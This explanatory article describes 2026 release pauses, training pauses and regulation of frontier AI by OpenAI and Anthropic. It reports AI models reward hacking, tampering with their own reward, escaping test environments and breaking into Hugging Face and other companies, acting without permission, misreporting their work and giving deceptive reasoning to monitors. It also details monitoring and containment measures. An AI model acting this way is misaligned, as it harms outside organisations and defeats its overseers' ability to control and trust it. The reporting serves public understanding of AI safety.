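# Release pauses, training pauses and binding regulation of frontier AI

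## How a frontier model is built and released, and what a pause can mean

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Only a few companies build such models. In 2026, two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), held back finished models or delayed training new ones, citing safety. The United States had no binding federal law on frontier AI at the time, and with a few exceptions, the companies chose themselves when to stop and restart.

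Companies and newspapers called most of these decisions pauses. The word covers several different acts, because a developer can stop work on a model at several stages, and work at the other stages usually continues.

### From pretraining to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes development in stages that often overlap, but the order is roughly the same for every model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because the company published accounts of it at several points during development.

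Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. A model begins as a huge collection of numbers, called weights, with no useful pattern in them. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model predicts the next piece of text in a very large body of data, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each error. The weights hold everything the model learns, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Pretraining needs so much hardware and data that policies limiting access to either affect it strongly. If a developer stops before the run begins, there is no new model for anyone to misuse or steal.

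Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. Engineers give the model tasks, each in a small software world called an environment, and reward it when it succeeds. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped this stage for two weeks on its newest models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The Indian Express identified the model as Astra.

A developer can also undo part of this stage by returning to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. In February 2026, engineers at Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this and other behavior as signs of reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task. They discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment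 and security efforts* (2026).

The same post describes an experiment that shows what can go wrong at this stage. Anthropic deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations afterwards, the model tried to escape its test enclosure, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Before that training, the same model had behaved far better. All 80 environments were flawed, so the result overstates what an ordinary training run would produce, though that spring Anthropic had flagged over 10% of its own production environments for problems. A developer that waits until release to intervene may find that the model has already learned to behave badly.

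Testing takes place during and after training, often with safeguards reduced so that testers can see what the model is capable of. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, after tests of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's rulebook defines "critical" roughly as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

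Tests can do harm. In July 2026 several OpenAI models got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the model mainly responsible was a research model it used only internally. Tests can also miss problems. After Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems, the company admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Any pause that ends when a model passes its tests could therefore end with such problems undetected.

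Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff use the model, whether or not the developer plans to release it. Staff may have it write code, run for long stretches as an autonomous agent, or help build the next model, which can then help build the one after that. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. A company can also hold a model back at this stage. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited staff use of at least one model while it continued testing.

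The developer then releases the model outside the company. In a restricted release, only selected users get it. OpenAI began a phased release of Astra on 3 September, starting with businesses to give them time to fix weaknesses in their systems, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic had earlier released Mythos in a similar way, and more than 150 organisations could use it by June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. A general release opens the model to the public, usually with classifiers, which are automatic filters that check inputs and outputs and block forbidden uses. The line between restricted and general release is not sharp. On the day Astra's phased rollout began, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) already described the model as broadly deployed.

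A developer can reverse even a general release by switching the model off, as long as the weights stay on its computers. In June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026).

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, and no one can recall the copies afterward. OpenAI gave this reason in 2025 when it delayed its own downloadable model for more safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. A pause on such a model can therefore only have an effect before the weights are published.

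### Three kinds of pause

A *training pause* is a temporary halt or delay to the large computing runs that make models more capable. It can happen before or during pretraining, or during reinforcement learning (RL). It can also be partial. For example, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two weeks ended, while smaller runs went ahead.

In a *release pause*, a company temporarily stops making new models available to anyone outside it, though it may continue training and internal use. OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), but planned to keep refining the underlying model (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

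A *waiting period* is a fixed time after training during which the developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones, but may use it for other work inside the company. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period in which work on security and on alignment (making models behave as people intend) may start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

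A few of the 2026 stops fit none of these definitions. For example, Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity testing over the summer, and its limit on staff use of a new model was broader than a waiting period.

### Four features of a pause, and of a law

A full description of a pause must specify which stage of building or releasing a model it stops, whom it binds, how long it lasts and what ends it.

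Most of the pauses in 2026 each applied to only one company. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which the company can decide for itself, from pacing across the field, which requires government and industry to coordinate and outsiders to be able to check. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic argued in June that a lab halting alone would achieve much less than a joint halt because competitors would move ahead. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's training pauses a good first step but wanted pacing across all the leading developers that others could predict and verify.

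A pause can have a fixed length, or it can have an exit condition, which is a test that someone must pass before the pause ends, however long that takes. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sees pacing as taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, with no fixed duration. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run combines the two approaches. It lasts at least six weeks and will last longer if the company, which judges its own progress, is not satisfied with that progress by January.

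The condition for ending a pause can be worded so that it is unclear whether anyone can meet it. The US government's stated condition for restoring Fable 5 in June was that Anthropic fix a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The newsletter *AI #173* argued that a fix was impossible, because a model that can repair a security flaw in a program also reveals where the flaw was. Access returned within weeks, so either a fix was possible or officials accepted something less.

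Binding regulation, meaning legal rules that apply whether or not a company agrees and that carry penalties for breach, has the same four features with different values:

- What it stops: a law can attach to any stage, and it need not stop anything outright. It can let training or release go ahead on conditions. Coverage may still have holes; *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), for one, treats it as unsettled whether the European Union's AI Act reaches models that a company uses only internally.
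- Whom it binds: every developer that meets the legal definition, including the ones that objected and the ones that did not exist when the law passed.
- How long it lasts: until lawmakers change it, unless they wrote in an expiry date.
- What ends it: for a given model, the restriction lifts when the developer meets a standard that someone else wrote, and usually someone else decides whether it has.

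The June suspension falls somewhere in between. It was legally binding, but it applied to one company's models for a few weeks and set no standing rule for other companies.

### The 2023 open letter

The idea of pausing AI reached a wide public in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to human survival, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

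Judged by the four features, the request was fairly complete. It named a stage (training), a set of parties (all key actors) and a minimum length, and the signatories wanted the halt to be "public and verifiable". If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium, a temporary ban. The request was weakest on how the pause would end. Labs and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the signatories did not say that training must stay off until the protocols existed. Within days, the institute conceded in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance work would take longer than six months. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence gives no length and instead calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus on safety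 and strong public support.

The institute also clarified that it was asking only for a training pause. Systems already on the market could stay there, and most AI research could continue. It suggested deciding which training runs to pause by the amount of computation they used, as a proxy for how powerful the resulting model would be.

No such halt followed, as MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted, and no government imposed the moratorium. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected instead that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and passed over harms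 already under way.

People still confuse different kinds of pause, a problem the institute tried to clear up in 2023. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeated that "stopping or pausing AI development" was neither feasible nor desirable, but also announced that Anthropic had paused general releases and delayed a training run. He evidently meant that some larger kind of pause was neither feasible nor desirable, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, had to guess that it was an American halt that China did not join. Reporters mixed up the two measures Anthropic did take. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) refers to a release pause, but the article describes a delay in training. Johnson applied the training delay's six weeks to the release pause, which has no set length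 and is to end when Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve.

### The pauses of 2026

Sorted by date and kind, the main stops of the year were these:

- April: Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations (restricted release), part of a timeline in The Next Web.
- June: Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under US export controls (government-ordered withdrawal).
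- By late July: OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after US officials raised concerns, Fortune reported (release pause under government pressure).
- August: OpenAI stopped RL on its newest models for two weeks (training pause).
- August: Anthropic stopped its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks (partial training pause).
- September: OpenAI halted training, testing and other runs involving tool use on its most capable models after an agent slipped past network restrictions, Digital Trends reported (partial training pause, and more).
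- 28 September: OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (release pause).
- 30 November: Anthropic disclosed that it had paused general release of new frontier models (release pause).
- 30 November: Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, as WSOC-TV reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (training pause).
- 30 November: Anthropic announced its 14-day trial, Scripps News reported (waiting period).

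The June and July entries involved government action. In the others, a single company decided what to stop and could decide when to resume. The public notices release pauses most easily because a product fails to appear. Can a brief, public release pause achieve what a law would?

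## What a release pause stops and what it leaves running

During a release pause, people outside the company cannot use a new model to do harm, but they also cannot benefit from it or examine it. Work inside the company can continue. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). A release pause blocks only external deployment, so how much it improves safety depends on where the harm would have come from.

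### Mythos, Astra and the November hold

Developers held models back long before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, and had by then seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not take back the weights once it had published them, so releasing them in stages let it look for misuse before each larger release.

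Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it was worried about a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a tool as good. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not establish how much the model helped in practice with finding them.

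The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In effect, better safeguards were the condition for ending the pause. Most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Mythos from late February, more than three months before Fable's launch, according to a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used in Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (2026).

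OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because the model had regressed in two areas of safety. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model wrote better than earlier ones and could finish more hard tasks unaided, but it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less likely to reduce its effort when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

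This pause had no exit condition, because OpenAI dropped the model, keeping only its base for further training, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In the meantime, customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

By then, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models, for a separate reason. Another model had got past its network restrictions on 20 September. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run ended about two and a half hours later. The release pause and the training pause overlapped for a while.

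Under the hold disclosed on 30 November, Anthropic sets the standard that its misuse classifiers must reach and will decide when they have reached it. Models already on sale are unaffected, and the company had updated both Mythos and Fable in recent months, Scripps News noted. Smaller-scale research inside the company continues. Anthropic has also limited staff use of one model, which a release pause does not require. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* describes this limit as a postponed internal deployment.

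Both times, Anthropic was mainly worried that users would misuse a model, while OpenAI was worried that its model would harm users. A company may reasonably trust its own engineers with a tool that it would keep from criminals, but a model that conceals what it has done is a problem for the engineers too.

### What a release pause does well

A developer can prevent outsiders from misusing a new model by not giving them access. This requires no legislation or agreement with rivals, takes effect the same day, and is easy for anyone to see. It also protects customers from the model's own bad behavior, which was the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

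A developer can also withhold only part of a model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it kept the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Other customers were to get the rest of the model within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Withholding the whole model would have been defensible, because it was the first that OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Withholding one dangerous ability costs a company less than withholding the whole model, so the company may keep the restriction longer.

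Unlike a plain refusal to release, restricted release lets defenders use the model while most attackers cannot. The developer only partly controls how long this head start lasts. OpenAI warned in August that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon match the capabilities its own models had shown in July. The head start ends when the pause ends or when someone else offers a comparable model, whichever comes first. A pause of a few months can cover most of the time before a comparable model appears, but a much longer pause by a single company would add little.

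Limiting a model to chosen defenders can leave important software less protected. The programmer Simon Willison argued on his blog that the July incident was the strongest example yet of unequal access to models hurting efforts to secure software. An attacker needs only one weak component, which could be a small library that thousands of companies rely on but whose maintainers may not be among the organisations that Anthropic chose.

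A release pause is more useful when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because a mistaken release can't be undone. The three holds of 2026 lacked this advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic would have run those models on computers they controlled, so they could have switched the models off later.

Agreement is also easiest to reach on release. The Stanford professor Andrew B. Hall doubts that a global pause on AI would work, especially for Chinese companies and open-source models, but thinks a narrower deal might be possible, such as slowing consumer releases separately from development (The Executive Brief relayed his comments from Business Insider). Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds competing models, backed Amodei's call for pacing in September with the words "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk also reshared a July interview in which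 he had proposed that competitors get early access to one another's models and look for security risks before release. Research could continue under either plan while public release was delayed.

### Harm before release

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of whether serious harm can come before release. The research model mainly responsible, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was one of several that began reinforcement learning in May and June. OpenAI never intended to release any of them. Over several days of testing under reduced safeguards, many copies of the model worked together without permission, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and its staff made the connection the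 next day.

A release pause could not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking out of testing, because the incident involved no release and no customers. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reported that it too was running inside the test with its refusals turned down.

OpenAI's investigation also showed that the test lacked protections that its products have. In a similar test with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding, but not in these tests. That monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The model was therefore probably more dangerous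 to people outside the company during testing than it would have been as a released product. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar accidents at other developers. On 30 July, Anthropic said a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had shown that Claude broke into three organisations. Meta reported a break-in by its Muse model on 5 August, and Google admitted on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. All of these happened during testing, so Anthropic's suspension of cybersecurity testing applied to the stage where the harm had occurred. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the suspension covered outside tests of pre-release models and, briefly, the company's own tests.

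A release pause can even add to this risk, because developers usually hold a model back to test it more, often with its safeguards reduced. Extra weeks of such testing help only if the developer has first secured the test environment.

Theft of weights is another danger that begins before release. A thief can copy a model from the developer's computers as soon as it is worth copying, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that insiders are a threat as well as outside hackers. Researchers often work with versions that have no guardrails. A release pause may help a little, since the company does not yet have to put copies of the weights in its cloud partners' data centres. But an unreleased model is a more attractive target, because a spy or criminal cannot buy access to it. Security measures address theft more directly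 than a pause does. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and isolated its systems more strictly. Anthropic set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights.

### The widening gap between internal and public models

Research inside the company also continues during a release pause, and AI now does much of it. Transformer reported that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. If the company's newest model is better at this work, staff have good reason to use it even if customers can't.

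Suppose a developer's internal models are improving at twice their former rate, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic. If the developer stops releasing models for three months, its public models stay the same while its internal ones make six months of progress at the old rate, so the gap between them grows by six months. More generally, the added gap is the length of the pause multiplied by the speed-up. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's range for the speed-up is about 1.3 to 3, so the same pause would add about four to nine months.

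The formula assumes that internal research continues at full speed and that the developer would otherwise have released improvements as they came. Anthropic delayed a training run at about the same time as its November hold, so its gap should grow more slowly than the formula implies. The gap may also remain after a pause ends. If the developer then releases the model it held back three months earlier, the public gets only what was ready when the pause began.

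Brinton roughly measured the actual gap at Anthropic by comparing the best model that most employees could use with the best that the public could use, for each day from late February to late September. Employees were ahead by an average of about 5 points on the capability index in METR's chart. Accounting for the weeks when Fable was off the market raises the average to 5.4. The increase is small and follows from the arithmetic, but it confirms that the gap widens when the public loses access to a model that the company can still use.

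While the gap lasts, the developer has abilities that nobody else can buy. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other mathematical problems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. A similar lead in hacking would be more troubling. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview had proved AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". Project Glasswing extended that advantage to more organisations, all chosen by one company.

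The gap might grow even if no one announced a pause. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that releasing a model is becoming less attractive to a leading developer. A release slows research because it takes a great deal of work on filters, interfaces, legal review and extra training for tasks that the company's own researchers do not need. Each release may also provoke the public or the government, particularly once models begin to replace office workers. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first also has less reason to care about this year's sales.

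If Patel is right, a release pause that looks like a sacrifice could benefit the company. The 2026 cases are hard to read that way, because Amodei called the delays costly and Anthropic had been a listed company for only eleven days when it announced the November hold. But the incentive Patel describes would get stronger as AI takes over more of the research, and outsiders would have trouble telling a release pause for safety from one for advantage.

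### Less outside scrutiny

Once a model is on sale, customers, academics and rival companies can look for its faults. During a release pause, outsiders depend largely on what the developer tells them.

In 2026, disclosure often took a long time. In May, OpenAI publicised the mathematical achievements of an unreleased model. The same model had ignored an instruction to keep some test results private, got onto the internet and posted them on a public website. OpenAI did not disclose this until July, which Transformer calculated was at least ten weeks after it happened. Google disclosed the intrusions about four months after they happened, and only after the Wall Street Journal had asked. In the Hugging Face case, the victim was the first to disclose what had happened.

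Outsiders can also misjudge the overall pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump with Mythos and an otherwise fairly steady trend. The acceleration appears when METR adds the internal models to the chart. A long release pause would stop even new public evidence from appearing while legislators were deciding how urgently to act.

A developer can make up for some of this by giving outsiders access. METR could draw its chart because Anthropic gave it internal information, though Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Restricted release also lets people with no stake in praising a model use it. But a pause still reduces the number and variety of people examining the model. A handful of evaluators with good access will probably understand a model's training better than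 any customer could, but they will not try the millions of odd things that customers try.

### Computing power that customers are not using

Serving a popular model takes many chips. If the company does not release the model, it could use those chips for research instead. A release pause would then speed up AI development, although people think of it as slowing AI down.

There is little direct evidence on whether this happened in 2026, because no public figures show how OpenAI or Anthropic divided its computing power between customers and research before and during a release pause. Research could clearly have used any spare capacity. OpenAI said in July that the share of its computing power used to write code internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer. This autumn, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for, among other things, spending heavily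 on computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, including the delay to Mythos. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, sets out the exchange. Amodei's list doesn't contradict the complaint about spending, because a company can give up sales of a new model while it spends heavily on research.

A short release pause probably frees only a modest number of chips, because customers keep using the old model, which needs chips too. The only chips freed are those that would have served the extra demand attracted by the new model. Withdrawing a model already in use, as Anthropic had to do with Fable in June, should free much more. But over a longer period, lower sales leave a company with less money for chips. The worry about freed chips is therefore most serious for a developer with plenty of cash that pauses for several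 months and has research projects waiting.

A developer could remove the worry by committing the spare capacity to something else, such as safety work or cheaper access to existing models. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest something similar in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If automated research becomes dangerous, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. A release pause without such a commitment does nearly the reverse, because it limits the spread of AI while letting the research continue.

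### Models that may never be fit for release

All of this assumes that a release pause ends, but in November people at both companies were asking whether future pauses would. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of the internal discussions and reported on 24 November that many employees questioned whether the technology had become too powerful for the public. The most advanced internal models had reportedly given deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah relayed that the debate included whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only.

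Patel thinks that would be the worst outcome. He argues that a developer has to solve all the problems of public release, and some harder ones, before it can safely let a model build its successor. If the company's monitors cannot catch a user who wants help with a bioweapon, they will not catch a group of agents quietly sabotaging the next model's training data. He compares keeping a model for internal use only to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He proposes barring developers from using a model to build a better one until the public has had the first model for at least 90 days.

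The argument works better for some faults than for others. Millions of strangers can use a public model, and a few of them will spend weeks looking for a way around its safeguards. A company has far fewer staff and knows who they are, so a model can be reasonably safe for internal use but unsafe to release. Anthropic believed more or less this about Mythos. The argument fails for a model that deceives the people it works for. Anthropic appears to accept this, since its spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", a remark that IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also carried. Some of the employees had already gone further and wanted the companies to stop training new models.

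## What a training pause stops and how much time it buys

A training pause prevents some harms that a release pause cannot. If a company has not trained a model, staff cannot lose control of it during a test, thieves cannot copy its weights, and researchers cannot use it to build the next one. But the company still has every model it trained earlier, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had models that had broken into other organisations' systems.

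A training pause also gains less time than its length suggests, because much of a developer's research does not depend on the paused run.

### Four ways to hold back training

The earliest option is to delay the start of pretraining, as Anthropic did in November. A developer can instead halt reinforcement learning (RL), but by then the base model produced by pretraining already exists and could be stolen. Halting RL stops the model from getting better at long tasks and from learning bad habits in the process. It also removes one source of accidents, since the model runs code and uses tools in many RL environments. Nolan reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic traced part of the summer's trouble to these environments.

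Another option is to cap computing power. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A cap on a single training run is easy to state, but it becomes less effective whenever engineers find a way to get the same result with fewer calculations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap could also cover the small experiments in which engineers find those savings.

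Finally, developers can agree not to train past a certain level of capability until they have shown that they can handle a model at that level. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a related rule requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Someone would then have to judge whether the documentation is good enough, and the AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, still wants governments to have the power to block training, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

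### Perplexity as a common limit

A capability threshold needs a measure that several companies can use. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, the developer takes text kept out of training and has the model predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the penalty for that token is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches zero. The average penalty over the whole text is the log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, so a lower value of either means the model predicts the text better.

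A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. The log-perplexity is then ln 2, or about 0.69.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki made the proposal, gives scores for the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki saw transformative cybersecurity and mathematical abilities in models that scored below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76, and the range from 0.70 to 0.68 corresponds to a perplexity of almost exactly 2.

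Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Once developers reached the milestone, they would set the next limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the plan on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said the conditions for crossing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

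Perplexity has advantages as a yardstick. Ordinary benchmarks become too easy for models within a few years, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. It also works the same way whether people or AI models did the research. Because prediction error falls fairly predictably as computing power grows, engineers can use small runs to estimate where a large one will end up, and can stop the large run before it finishes. Most capability tests, by contrast, need a finished model, which may detect that it is being tested.

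The measure also has serious weaknesses, four of which Pachocki concedes. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Predicting text is not a task that anyone cares about in itself. The measure misses progress made after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that minimum, a small improvement in the score could mean a large jump in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow uneven increases in risk.

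The gains that perplexity misses after pretraining matter most for a pause. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, mostly through reinforcement learning. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

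Comparing models from different companies looks like an easier problem to solve. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores were directly comparable because both companies split text into tokens the same way. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead of per token. They would also need a shared set of test data that none of them had trained on.

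Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit at 0.70 would rest on extrapolation from a handful of OpenAI models. A higher limit would be safer. It would also leave more time to respond if someone broke the agreement, because they would have further to go from the limit to a dangerous model. But it would bind the leading companies almost at once, while those behind could keep training until they caught up.

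Even so, perplexity is probably a better basis for a limit than computing power alone. The main reason, given by a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, is that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company could keep those gains under a fixed cap on calculations, but they would show up in its perplexity score.

### OpenAI's halt in August

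No such limit existed when OpenAI stopped training in the summer. The company stopped because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI suspended work on its research computers in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. The suspension covered tests as well as training. Engineers soon reopened a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

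OpenAI halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run had to wait longer, until smaller runs had tested the new safeguards and produced more evidence that the models were aligned. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

During this time, engineers isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and the company's other networks, so that a single breach would not provide a way out. They removed shared services that a model might exploit and began using models to attack the defences continuously. Safety and alignment work moved to the secured systems first. Many other Astra workloads were still waiting to move when OpenAI described the changes on 18 August.

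OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and flag anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

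OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, the company could then do only about 83% (1/1.2) of the work it did before. Over 12 weeks, it would lose as much work as if it had stopped completely for two. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI can buy more chips and the overhead varies by task, but a lasting safeguard may slow training more than a short pause does.

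The halt also took people away from other work. Brockman said OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

The two-week pause did not make OpenAI's systems secure. OpenAI had to stop training its most capable models again in September, and the model that got past its network restrictions had kept running for much longer after the alert than the new procedure was meant to allow. OpenAI resumed RL on frontier models on 1 October, now without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. At about the same time, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

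It is unclear what became of the largest planned run. OpenAI's October announcement was about frontier RL in general, and NDTV did not report whether that run had begun. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so if the run was still on hold, the hold had not prevented that release.

### Anthropic's delay from November to January

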